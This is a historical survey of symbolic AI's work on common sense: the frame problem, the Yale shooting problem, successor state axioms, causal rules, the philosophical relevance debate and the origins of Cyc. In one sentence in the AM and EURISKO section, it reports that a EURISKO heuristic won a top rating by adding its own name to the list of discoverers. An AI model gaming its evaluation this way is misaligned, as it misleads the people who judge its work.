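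Hayes's own sample was a set of axioms for liquids. Liquids are awkward for logic because they don't come as separate objects. If you pour a glass of milk into a jug that already contains some, it is unclear how many things there are afterwards. Hayes allowed two ways of identifying a liquid. A particular portion of milk remains the same portion wherever it goes, while "the milk in the jug" is whatever milk the jug contains, and can grow or shrink. He also sorted the states of a liquid by whether it is in bulk or in drops, still or moving, and in a container, on a surface or unsupported.

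Axioms then connect these states. Informally, liquid with no support falls, liquid in an upright container stays there unless the container leaks or overflows, and liquid that lands on a flat surface spreads. Together, rules like these predict that milk from an upset jug will spread over the table, run off the edge and make a puddle on the floor.

In this work Hayes replaced situations with histories. A history is a bounded piece of space with a beginning and an end in time, such as the milk's fall from the table to the floor, whereas a situation covers the whole universe. He expected histories to ease the frame problem, since things can affect each other only where their histories meet. A kettle in the next room can't empty the jug, so nobody needs an axiom about it. But to prove that the jug stays full, a program must still establish that nothing else reaches it.

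Most later researchers built programs for restricted domains. *The Naive Physics Perplex* (Davis, 1998) compares Hayes's plan with the microworlds they used, each of which covers a small range of phenomena. A microworld is much easier to finish and check. However, a microworld for liquids and another for solid objects don't form a theory of a kitchen unless their terms fit together, which was one of Hayes's reasons for wanting a large theory.

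### Preferring the fewest abnormalities

A theory of everyday physics also needs defaults, because jugs sometimes crack. McCarthy had introduced circumscription in 1980 so that a program could assume there were no obstacles beyond those its facts implied. By the middle of the decade he was applying it to the frame problem too. In place of all the frame axioms, the builder writes one persistence axiom:

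- IF fact f holds in situation s, and f is not abnormal with respect to action a in s, THEN f holds in result(a, s).

"Abnormal" here means only that the action stops the fact from holding. For example, the builder adds an axiom stating that going to sleep is abnormal with respect to being awake. A model is minimal if removing some of its abnormalities and adding none would always violate the axioms. Circumscription permits a conclusion only if it is true in every minimal model.

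When minimal models differ on a point, the program draws no conclusion about it, which is sometimes right. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not. Nixon was therefore either an abnormal Quaker or an abnormal Republican, and these facts alone give no basis for deciding which.

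### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, both at Yale University, then applied circumscription to a very short story, which they discussed at greater length in a journal article in 1987. A man is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while and shoots him. (In later versions he is called Fred and is a turkey.) They needed four axioms:

- Fred is alive in the starting situation.
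- After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
- IF the gun is loaded in s, THEN being alive is abnormal with respect to shooting in s, and Fred is dead in result(shoot, s).
- Facts that are not abnormal persist, as in the persistence axiom above.

At least one abnormality is unavoidable. If there were none before the shot, Fred would still be alive and the gun still loaded when somebody fired it, and the third axiom would then make the shot itself abnormal. The axioms have two minimal models, each with a single abnormality:

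| | At the start | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected model | alive | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead | being alive, with respect to shooting |
| Other model | alive | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive | being loaded, with respect to waiting |

In the second model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. No axiom gives waiting this effect, but none rules it out. Only the preference for few abnormalities could exclude this model, and it has no more of them than the expected one. One can arrive at it by working backwards. If nothing abnormal happens when somebody fires the gun, Fred survives, so the gun wasn't loaded. But it was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during it.

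A program using circumscription can therefore conclude only that Fred ends up either alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott got the same two outcomes from Reiter's default logic and from a nonmonotonic logic McDermott had helped invent, and again when they changed the notation for time. Researchers had long assumed that these logics would handle persistence, but few had checked whether the formal rules gave the answers they expected.

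This failure differs from the measles diagnosis. All four axioms are true of the story and the expected answer is obvious, but the rule for reasoning with defaults does not produce it.

Yoav Shoham proposed preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. Fred's death comes after the wait, so this preference selects the expected model. Vladimir Lifschitz built a similar ordering into a new form of circumscription, and Kautz, in *The Logic of Persistence*, reached a solution by generalizing circumscription in another way. Hanks and McDermott were not satisfied with Shoham's and Lifschitz's proposals, because circumscription was supposed to be a simple rule that would work for any problem, and now somebody had to decide on the right answer and design a preference to produce it. They also noted that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume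 that the gun was no longer loaded.

A preference for late changes also gives bad explanations. *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989) describes a "murder mystery" in which somebody shoots at Fred and then waits, after which Fred is dead. We aren't told whether the gun was loaded. The obvious explanation is that it was, but a program that postpones abnormalities as long as it can will conclude that the gun was empty and that Fred survived the shot, then died during the wait without any cause.

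### McDermott's critique and the replies

McDermott had supported the logical programme but had given up on it by the time his critique appeared. In a review of the critique, Reichgelt (1987) lists him with Hayes and McCarthy among the programme's supporters.

McDermott argued that the programme made sense only if a significant part of thinking is deduction. In that case, researchers can write down what people know, work out on paper what follows from it, and leave the program until later. But he thought most everyday inferences are not deductions. When you find an empty soda cup, you infer that somebody drank the soda. This is a good explanation, but you can't prove it, because the soda may have leaked or somebody may have poured it away. People also rarely prove that their plans will work before carrying them out. Logicians had hoped that nonmonotonic logic would cover such cases, but the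 shooting problem had made him doubt it. He concluded that researchers could not study knowledge apart from the process that uses it. They would have to write programs without a logical theory to show that the programs were right.

Other researchers disagreed about how much of logic was left after McDermott's critique. Doyle, who had invented the nonmonotonic logic with McDermott, largely agreed with him in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987). Bobrow and Stefik thought McDermott had not gone far enough, and in *Searching Beyond Reason* (1987) they compared him to a child who has reasons to doubt Santa Claus but doesn't want to believe them. Israel, in *On McDermott's First Critique* (1987), wanted to settle first what the logical position was. Hewitt's draft reply, *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), called the critique valuable but somewhat superficial.

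McCarthy (1986), in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, answered McDermott's paper point by point. McCarthy wrote that formal nonmonotonic reasoning was less than ten years old, and that his group had produced two formalisms that solved the problem of Fred's death since McDermott wrote the paper. He accepted that McDermott might find a harder problem that would take years to solve, but expected anyone who looked for an alternative to logic to end up reintroducing most of it.

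He also conceded that the inference from the soda cup involves more than deduction, and that nobody had yet managed to write down what people know apart from how they use it. He attributed this to the lack of a general enough formalism. He thought Hayes's histories were the wrong basis for one because they complicated most everyday reasoning for no benefit. Common-sense physics has to work without exact measurements or a clear boundary around the thing observed, and a physicist's formula is useful only in combination with it. For example, you can calculate a building's height by dropping a barometer off it and timing the fall, but you need common sense to choose the formula and to know when to look at your watch.

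McCarthy held that people plan by doing something very like proving that a plan works within a model of the situation, but that deciding whether the model matches the world well enough for the purpose also takes other kinds of reasoning. This is a large concession for anyone who wants dependable behaviour from a hand-built world model, because a proof that a rowboat will cross the river can be perfect within the model even if the actual boat has no oars.

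### Reiter's successor state axioms

McCarthy was right that logicians would solve the shooting problem. In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a solution in ordinary logic, without circumscription or any preference among models. He built on work by several people, including Lenhart Schubert, whose axioms listed the possible explanations for a change.

According to Brachman and Levesque's course slides, *KR & R* (2005), once the builder has written down all the effects of every action, a solution to the frame problem should supply everything about what stays the same. Reiter did this with one successor state axiom for each fluent. In the general form, a fluent is true after an action if and only if either the action makes it true, or it was already true and the action doesn't make it false.

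For the shooting story, suppose the gun holds one bullet, so that firing it also unloads it, and that all three actions are always possible. The symbol ↔ means "if and only if", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

- Loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ shoot)
- Alive(result(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

The builder adds that Fred is alive in S0 and that load, wait and shoot are three different actions. The outcome now follows one step at a time:

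- S1 = result(load, S0). The action is load, so the gun is loaded. Fred was alive and the action isn't shoot, so he is alive.
- S2 = result(wait, S1). The gun was loaded and the action isn't shoot, so it is still loaded. Fred is still alive.
- S3 = result(shoot, S2). The action is shoot and the gun was loaded, so Fred is not alive. The gun is now empty.

The gun stays loaded during the wait, because under the first axiom a loaded gun becomes unloaded only if somebody fires it. The "only if" halves of the axioms also solve the murder mystery. Fred is dead after the wait, and waiting never kills him, so he was dead before it. He was alive before the shot, and only a shot from a loaded gun kills him, so the gun was loaded.

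With ten actions and 20 fluents, Reiter's method needs 20 successor state axioms and ten precondition axioms, which state when each action is possible. These 30 axioms replace the effect axioms and the roughly 400 frame axioms. The count leaves out 45 statements that the actions are all different from one another, but these are very short and a computer can write them. If each action changes two fluents, each successor state axiom covers one action on average, so the axioms stay short. An eleventh action that changes two fluents would need one new precondition axiom and changes to two successor state axioms, instead of up to 40 new frame axioms.

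Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, points out that successor state axioms solve the problem of representing what stays the same but not of inferring it, since a program must still carry each fact forward one action at a time. Thielscher's notation represents the whole state as a single expression and describes each action by what it removes and adds, so all the other facts carry over together. This resembles the STRIPS rule but has a proper logical meaning.

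Reiter also assumed that the effect axioms cover every way a fluent can change. Schubert, in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*, illustrates this assumption with a wall that changes colour if and only if somebody paints or wallpapers it. This axiom is adequate for a story about decorators but not for a real house, where sunlight and cigarette smoke also change the colour of walls.

If the assumption is false, the program can prove things that are not true. Suppose a friend of Fred's secretly takes out the bullet during the wait. The axioms still prove that Fred is dead after the shot. If somebody then tells the program that Fred is alive, its knowledge base contains a contradiction, because ordinary logic cannot withdraw the earlier conclusion. McCarthy's version handles this case better. When told that Fred is alive, it drops the expected model and keeps the one that had been a problem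 for circumscription, so it correctly concludes that the gun became unloaded during the wait.

The builder can repair Reiter's version by adding an unload action, but this helps only if the program's input shows when the friend uses it. The precondition axioms have a similar weakness because each is also an "if and only if", so the qualification problem remains.

### The suitcase with two latches

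Reiter's method also requires the builder to work out every indirect effect beforehand. Stating a general law and letting the program find these effects would save labour, but Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, argued that laws about which facts can be true together are too weak for this.

His example, which became a standard one, is a suitcase with a spring and two latches. It opens when both latches are up. At the start the second latch is up, the first is down and the suitcase is shut. Somebody lifts the first latch. The natural law to write is this:

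- Constraint: IF both latches are up, THEN the suitcase is open.

Once the action raises the first latch, something else has to change to satisfy the constraint. The suitcase may open, as it should, or it may stay shut while the second latch drops. Both outcomes satisfy the constraint because, in logic, "if both latches are up, the suitcase is open" is equivalent to "if the first latch is up and the suitcase is shut, the second latch is down". A preference for few changes doesn't help, because each outcome has one change besides the first latch.

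People have no trouble choosing, because they know that the latches hold the suitcase shut and that a shut suitcase doesn't pull its latches down. Lin put this direction into the logic with a new term, Caused(p, v, s), which means that something causes fact p to have the truth value v in situation s. The rule for the suitcase becomes:

- Causal rule: IF both latches are up in s, THEN Caused(open, true, s).

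Under further axioms, a fact takes any value it is caused to have and otherwise keeps its old one. The program assumes that the builder's rules cover every cause. Lifting the first latch causes it to be up. No rule that applies here causes the second latch to be down, so it stays up, which rules out the unwanted outcome in which it drops. Both latches are now up, so the causal rule applies and the suitcase opens.

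The same device solves the problem of the pen in the box. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (Lin, 2003) gives a rule for deliveries in which being inside a truck causes a package to be wherever the truck is. If the builder writes an equivalent rule for pens and boxes, and another that being in one room causes a thing not to be in any other, the pen moves to the garage with the box. The rule refers to places rather than actions, so it works whether the robot carries, pushes or posts the box.

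Lin's program automatically turned such rules into successor state axioms and STRIPS-style lists, which removed much of the clerical work. It required a finite list of the objects in the domain and went through the possible facts about them one by one. The builder still had to get the direction of each cause right, because the program would carry over an error such as a rule that a shut suitcase causes its second latch to drop.

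Some laws prevent an action instead of adding effects to it. If only one car fits in a garage, a car already inside keeps a second one from entering. McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, gave a way to write both kinds of law, using the rule that every change must have a cause. The builder again has to know which kind each law is, because "only one car fits" could also describe a ferry ramp where each new car pushes the last one off.

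### Elaboration tolerance and the egg

A gun is convenient to reason about when it is simply loaded or not. In 1997 Hayes contributed a "cruel and unusual" version of the story to Commonsense Reasoning's *Problem Page*, an online collection of test problems. In his version, somebody loads a gun, heats a branding iron until it is red-hot, or fills a small cup with a volatile poison. The weapon is then left undisturbed for five minutes, kept at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit for five minutes, left for two years on a table in a public place or in a safe, dipped in a bucket of water, or put in a ten-ton stamping mill. Then somebody uses it on Fred.

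People can answer most of these eighteen cases immediately. The gun is probably still loaded after two years in a safe, but the iron is cold. Five minutes at 1,000 degrees keeps the iron hot and may well set off the ammunition. A general assumption that facts persist is wrong for heat and volatile liquids, and right for bullets only in some conditions. Reiter's form gives the builder a place to list what cools an iron, but the builder still has to know the causes, include waiting among them, and specify how long the wait must be.

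Such variants test what McCarthy called elaboration tolerance, which is how easily somebody can extend a formal description to new circumstances without rewriting it. In the best case, adding a sentence is enough. His example in 1998 was again the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, to which he proposed many changes, such as that only one missionary and one cannibal can row. The three-digit representation cannot accommodate that change, because it records how many people are on the bank but not who they are, so the programmer has to start again. A logical description that names each person needs only an added sentence about who can row. Successor state axioms fall between these two. Adding a new way to unload a gun means editing the axiom for Loaded, although a program like Lin's can do the editing if the builder keeps a separate list of causes.

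The best-known test of such formalizations is the egg-cracking problem, which Ernest Davis contributed in 1997. A cook hits a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, pulls the halves of the shell apart with his fingers and lets the contents fall in, with the yolk unbroken. Researchers had to characterize the process and then say what happens in a long list of variants. In some variants, the cook hits the egg very fast or very slowly, or the egg is hard-boiled or replaced by a coconut. In others, the bowl is upside down, smaller than the egg, or made of loose-leaf paper or soft clay.

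Commonsense Reasoning required an acceptable solution to handle many variants of the problem and to contain core theories that researchers could reuse for other problems. Morgenstern, Shanahan and Lifschitz each wrote a logical solution. Morgenstern's *Mid-Sized Axiomatizations of Commonsense Problems* (2001) took 52 pages to treat the egg problem, whereas Hanks and McDermott had needed only four axioms for their shooting problem. By "mid-sized" she meant larger than the shooting and suitcase problems but much smaller than Cyc. Shanahan's *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning* used the event calculus, a logic in which events at particular times make facts start or stop being true. Shanahan, who was inspired by Hayes, complained that most logicians in AI invented new logics but made little effort to formalize common sense with them.

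These solutions describe the normal case, in which the cook cracks the egg properly. The variants require very different amounts of additional theory. A theory of containers that distinguishes upright ones from others can cover the upside-down bowl with one extra fact. Covering the paper bowl requires a theory of materials, in which a stiff edge cracks a shell and a floppy one gives way. Covering the speed of the blow requires at least a rough scale of force, since a slow blow does nothing and a very fast one smashes the egg. For the hard-boiled egg, the axioms must derive that the contents fall because they are liquid. If the builder simply wrote that the contents fall when the shell opens, the theory would give the wrong result.

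The *Problem Page* lists the solutions without scoring them on each variant, so their success rates cannot be compared. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence against brittleness, because Davis published the variants before anyone published a solution, and the builders could prepare for all of them. In 2007 other researchers outlined a solution that used rough numerical simulation instead of logic. They claimed that it was more tolerant of elaborations, but they too were judging their own method.

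Davis designed his other problems to expose programs that reach the right answers by making unrealistic assumptions. In one, Alice and Bob go into a closed room to plan a surprise present for their sister Carol, whose birthday is in two weeks. The plan fails if Carol is in the room, or if the door is open and she is next door. A program could get these answers by assuming that anything not mentioned is false. But it would then also conclude that nothing else happens to anyone for two weeks and that Carol knows nothing, and Davis counted either conclusion as a weakness in the theory. He believed this problem was solvable, but that very few of the others were unless researchers simplified them considerably.

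By 2001 logicians could state compactly how known actions change a known set of facts, and could derive indirect effects once someone had specified the direction of causation. They had no comparable method for discovering the causes or checking that none was missing. In the survey *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, Davis (2017) judged that time was the only domain in which representation was nearly solved. Researchers had done considerable work on space, physics and people's everyday understanding of each other's minds, but much remained unknown. They knew little about how to represent biology or social institutions.

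## 1983 to 2010: the dispute over whether relevance can be programmed

Reiter's successor state axioms give a program a compact way to compute what an action changes, but they don't help it decide which facts to consider. This hardly matters in a story with one gun and one turkey, because the program can go through everything it knows. A robot with a person's general knowledge couldn't do that before every movement. Philosophers therefore asked how a reasoner finds the facts relevant to a decision without examining everything it knows. This is the relevance problem, though most of them called it the frame problem.

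In his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to reconsider once the robot had begun to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it should consider that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it should consider that the shelf where the cup stood is now clear. The action has the same effects in both cases, so even a complete list of effects doesn't show which ones are relevant.

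### Three robots and a bomb

The best-known version of the problem is a story in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot named R1 (unrelated to Digital's program) learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, and R1 pulls the wagon out of the room to get the battery. R1 has the fact that the bomb is on the wagon in its knowledge base, but doesn't work out that the bomb will come out with the battery.

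Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has finished proving that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Their last robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore, until its bomb explodes too.

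R1 suffers from the ramification problem. A causal rule like Lin's, that whatever is on a wagon goes where the wagon goes, would fix this. R1D1 has such rules but nothing to limit their use. R2D1 may label every implication correctly, but the labels save no work because it has to derive each implication before labeling it. Dennett took a related point from Marvin Minsky of MIT. Because ordinary logic is monotonic, an axiom about relevance only adds more theorems, including dull ones about what is irrelevant.

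The designers overlooked backward chaining, a method that MYCIN already used. A robot could start from its goal of preserving the battery and look for anything that would destroy the battery. A nearby explosion would, so the robot works out where the bomb will be and finds the flaw in its plan without considering the walls. This is easy if the knowledge base has only one rule about what destroys batteries. A person also knows about fire, water, thieves and flights of stairs, and each of these leads to further questions. Backward chaining narrows the search, but the search still grows with the knowledge base.

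Dennett wrote that people know "trillions of things", among them that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives. A computer that checked a billion facts a second would need about 17 minutes to check a trillion, and a million such computers working in parallel would need a thousandth of a second. But the danger in his story comes from a pair of facts, that the wagon will move and that the bomb is on it. Checking every pair among a trillion facts would take the same million computers about 16 years.

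Knowing the probability of everything would not help either, because the robot would still have to find the figure that matters. Dennett imagines that R1D1 has a perfect figure for each effect of its action, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon and a 0.999996 chance that the room will contain no live elephants.

These robots are imaginary, but a program that follows the STRIPS rule will make R1's mistake, and one that checks everything will make R1D1's. People avoid both mistakes most of the time, though Dennett admitted that clever people also overlook obvious flaws in their plans. He thought they managed partly by checking their progress as they went, much as Shakey's monitor did.

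### Fodor's argument against computation

Fodor concluded that relevance was a barrier to any account of thinking as computation. He developed the argument most fully in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), and it goes roughly like this:

- Deciding what to believe depends on the whole body of one's beliefs. Any belief might bear on any other, and the merits of a new one depend on how well it fits with the rest.
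- A computation responds only to the local form of the symbols it works on, meaning their shapes and arrangement.
- It could therefore take account of a whole body of beliefs only by having all of them as its input, which isn't feasible for anyone who knows as much as a person does.
- So no feasible computation decides what to believe in the way that people do.

In one of Fodor's examples, the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow seriously complicates a trip to Chicago if you plan to sail there, but not if you plan to drive. The thought has the same form in both cases, so a process that examined only the thought couldn't determine how much trouble it causes. Fodor still thought computation could explain some of what the mind does, including vision. Two lines in an optical illusion look unequal even after you have measured them and found them equal, so vision apparently draws on very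 few beliefs.

Even if any belief might be relevant, a process doesn't have to examine every belief. A search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", among billions, in a fraction of a second, because it uses an index instead of reading the pages when the query arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but replies that the real mystery is how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant. The reply has some force, because an index leads from bombs to explosions only if a person or a learning process has already linked them. But missing links don't prove that the task is impossible, since they are faults much like the missing exceptions in GARVAN-ES1, which became rarer as people worked on the program.

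Fodor defended his claim about belief by comparing everyday thought with science, where a fact about plants might bear on a theory about stars. Tim Fuller and Richard Samuels denied that the comparison was useful. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* defends the comparison in part, arguing that everyday thought is like science but not precisely in the way Fodor claimed. The two differ in how much time they allow, which matters for robots. Scientists can take decades to notice such a connection, whereas R1 had to notice one before the bomb went off.

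*Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* argues that Fodor relied on a standard of rationality that nothing could satisfy. Drew McDermott had pointed out that people, such as novice chess players, often fail to foresee consequences even when they have all the information needed to derive them. Fodor answered that human fallibility doesn't tell a designer where to stop the search. That is true, but it shows only that the designer has an unsolved engineering problem, a much weaker conclusion than Fodor's original one.

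Fodor also called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) conceded that their theory doesn't solve the problem as Fodor defined it, but thought he had described a real concern wrongly. On their theory, people look for conclusions that change their beliefs a lot for little effort, and stop when they have found enough. This gives them a rough rule for when to stop thinking, though they won't always stop at the right point.

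### Fridgeons

Most symbolic programs already limited the work much as STRIPS did, by updating what an action affected and leaving the rest unchanged. McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy. It saves work only if most things stay the same when something happens. In 1987 Fodor attacked that assumption by inventing a property. A particle is a "fridgeon" exactly when Fodor's fridge is on. When he switches it on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, so a small action changes an astronomical number of things.

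A program can handle this easily by storing the single fact that the fridge is on and deriving the rest. But somebody had to decide to store facts about fridges and derive facts about fridgeons. Whether "most things stay the same" is true depends on which properties are counted, and the rule doesn't specify them. Nelson Goodman had found the same difficulty in learning from examples. He defined "grue" to apply to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green".

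More ordinary properties than fridgeons can cause the same trouble. Suppose a builder records how far each of 1,000 objects in a house is from the robot. Every step the robot takes may then put all 1,000 records out of date. If he records each object's position on a floor plan instead, a step changes only the robot's own position, and the program can calculate distances when it needs them. Both models are true, but the sleeping dog strategy works well only with the floor plan.

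In a hand-built world model, a person chooses which properties to include, often without noticing, so fridgeons don't stop anyone from building such a model. Lormand argued in *Framing the frame problem* (1990) that slight variations on familiar AI methods were enough to avoid such concepts. The example is more troubling for a program that must choose its own properties, which Meta-DENDRAL did not have to do.

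### Dreyfus on skill and stored facts

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT in the 1960s, objected to treating everyday know-how as stored facts at all. He argued this in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which, as Dennett noted, never explicitly mentions the frame problem.

Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, recalls that Minsky expected a few million facts about objects and their functions to be enough for common sense. Dreyfus thought the hard part was knowing which facts were relevant in a given situation. Minsky responded by grouping facts into frames (unrelated to frame axioms). A birthday party frame, for example, would list what is normally relevant at a birthday party. Dreyfus replied that the program must first recognize that it is at a party. If it needs another frame to pick out the features that show this, it also needs a frame for choosing that frame, and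 so on without end.

Dreyfus drew his alternative from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Someone leaving a familiar room goes out the door without first identifying an object, recalling that it is a door and inferring that she can go through it. On this view, experience changes how situations look rather than adding facts to a store, so a person who knows a city sees which way to go. Dreyfus called this skilled coping.

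The regress of frames assumes that a program can recognize a situation only by interpreting its features within a wider situation. But a smoke alarm recognizes one kind of emergency without doing this. A program could likewise guess the situation from crude cues, such as balloons and a cake, and revise the guess later. Dreyfus could reply that ordinary life has too many kinds of situation for such cues to work, but that is a claim about how often the cues fail, which the regress argument can't establish.

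Dreyfus's account of skill is plausible for using a door but less so for planning to move a piano. He allowed that people sometimes step back and work out what is relevant, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, he didn't explain how they do it. His account also relies on what skilled action feels like, which Dennett thought was poor evidence because people have conscious access only to the surface of their own thinking. A person may use thousands of stored facts on her way to the door without being aware of any. Salay, in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, also thinks Dreyfus was too hasty. Dreyfus himself accepted in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) that the failure of rule-based AI up to then didn't show it was impossible.

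### The world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, tried to build robots without a central world model. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he reported "a very successful series of mobile robots" that worked unsupervised in standard offices. SRI had painted the furniture for its robot Shakey, but Brooks's robots did not need this. His principle was to use the world as its own model, so the robot keeps reading its sensors and has no stored description to go out of date.

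Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory, collected empty soda cans this way. One part of its program drove it up to a can and stopped it there. The arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning, without any message from the part that drove. The hand closed when something broke a beam of light between the fingers. If somebody took the can away in the meantime, nothing broke the beam and the hand stayed open. A planner using the STRIPS rule would still have listed the can as on the desk.

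The robots showed that fast connections between sensing and acting can replace much stored knowledge when a robot moves around unprepared rooms, although "very successful" is Brooks's own description and not a measured rate. They didn't show that a robot can work out what is relevant. Dreyfus admired the approach but objected that the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. Brooks had chosen those features in advance, much as an expert-system builder chooses what to ask the user.

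Sensors also detect only what is present and in range. A robot of this kind in Dennett's story might see the bomb behind it in the corridor, but only after it had pulled the bomb out of the room. To foresee that the bomb would come along, it would have to represent something that hadn't happened yet.

Brooks's claim was narrower than his title suggests. He called representation the wrong unit for "the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems". *Brooks*, a set of course notes, suggests that this may leave room for representation in language, reasoning and memory. Brooks later remarked that critics often took him to be advocating no representation at all, a comment reproduced in *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical article. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, argues that Brooks's systems contain as much or as little representation as traditional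 ones, and that what he really rejected was central control.

Brooks and Dennett then worked on a more ambitious project, a humanoid robot called Cog, whose planned abilities included speech and hand-eye coordination. According to Dreyfus, Cog achieved none of its goals and was in a museum by 2007. Dennett told him that the project had progressed on all of them, but more slowly than expected, and blamed a shortage of graduate students. Dreyfus was not a neutral observer, but Cog clearly did not show that the methods behind the office robots would extend to human abilities.

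### Replies from logic and psychology

Hayes and McDermott complained that philosophers had changed the subject. The original frame problem was about notation, and by the 1990s logicians had more or less solved it. Dennett, who knew that Hayes called the broader problem "the whole pudding", had already apologized to McCarthy and Hayes for borrowing their term. Their complaint defends work like Reiter's well, but it doesn't address how a robot can find the one fact it needs among a trillion.

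In 2005, Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a solution based on Baars's theory of consciousness in *Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem*. In that theory, which Baars and Franklin (2003) summarize, the brain has many specialized networks that work unconsciously and in parallel. They compete and cooperate to put information into a global workspace, a brief memory that broadcasts its contents to all of them.

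In Dennett's story, the workspace would first broadcast the plan to pull out the wagon. The specialist in wall colours would have nothing to add, but the specialist in objects that rest on other objects would produce "the bomb will come too". If this won the competition, the workspace would broadcast it, and a specialist in explosions would respond. The system would find the dangerous pair of facts in two rounds, without checking every pair or needing a central process to label anything irrelevant.

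This is a good answer to the claim that a system must search one fact at a time, but it doesn't explain what makes the right specialist win. If the specialist in elephants competes too strongly, the robot will think about elephants instead of the bomb. A builder or a learning process still has to adjust how strongly each specialist competes, so the design divides the judgement of relevance into many small judgements. The paper argues that such a design could work, and draws only a tentative conclusion about the brain.

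Dreyfus and his followers hoped to avoid the problem by giving up representations, but Richard Samuels argued in 2010 that relevance is just as hard for rival accounts of the mind to explain.

### What a faster computer would fix

One way to tell these arguments apart is to imagine a computer that performs any finite amount of deduction instantly. With such a computer, R1D1 and R2D1 would save their batteries. Their failures are therefore evidence only against exhaustive search, which a builder can replace without changing the world model. Fodor's main argument would also no longer apply, because the computer could consider every belief at once. If the argument is sound for real computers, it rules out human-like belief revision by any computation, whether people wrote the model or a program learned it, so it isn't a specific objection to hand-written models. It also doesn't apply to systems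 with a small, fixed set of relevant facts, such as the Remote Agent.

Faster inference would not help R1, which lacks a causal rule, or a model with badly chosen properties. People can correct both faults, so neither rules out explicit models in general. Dreyfus's claim about skill, if correct, would rule them out, at least as a basis for everyday competence, because that competence would not consist of facts and inferences, however many or fast. The claim wouldn't rule out MYCIN, whose users recognized the situation for it when they decided that a patient might have an infection.

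Neither Dennett's story nor Fodor's argument shows how quickly the difficulty grows in practice. To find out, someone would have to enlarge a knowledge base from thousands of facts to millions and measure whether its answers became slower or worse.

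## 1984 to 2025: Cyc and the plan to write down common sense

Lenat's Cyc project tried to write down common sense in a large knowledge base. It began in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, that American computer companies had formed in response to a large Japanese programme. By 1995 the team had written about a million statements of everyday knowledge by hand. Lenat worked on Cyc until he died in 2023.

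### AM and EURISKO

Lenat came to the idea through two programs that made discoveries and then stalled. AM, his 1976 doctoral project, started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as generalizing any concept that has very few examples. AM combined and altered its concepts, kept those its heuristics rated as interesting, and arrived at the natural numbers and the primes. Lenat watched it run and named the concepts he recognized. After a while it produced little of interest. He estimated that each discovery used about two dozen heuristics and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so a few hundred heuristics could yield only a few hundred discoveries.

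Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also invent heuristics. It helped him win a fleet-design tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller in 1981 and 1982. He checked its work every morning and removed its bad rules, and he gave himself 60 percent of the credit for winning. One heuristic it invented earned a top rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture turned up. But EURISKO also stopped making new discoveries, because its rules for inventing rules were as easy to exhaust as AM's heuristics.

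Lenat concluded that people keep having ideas because they can draw analogies from everything else they know. He may have been right, but neither program tested that explanation, because he never gave either one a large store of general knowledge. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna also complained that his published account of AM was too vague to reproduce the program from.

### Lenat's hypothesis

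In 1985 Lenat and colleagues applied the same reasoning to expert systems, which have no general knowledge to use when their specialist rules don't cover a problem. Cyc was to supply the general facts found in an encyclopaedia and the common sense that encyclopaedia writers assume their readers have. It would also draw analogies with unrelated subjects. For instance, if it compared an infection to an invading army, advice about containing an enemy might suggest what to do next. A program with enough knowledge of these kinds should cope with unforeseen problems roughly as a doctor does.

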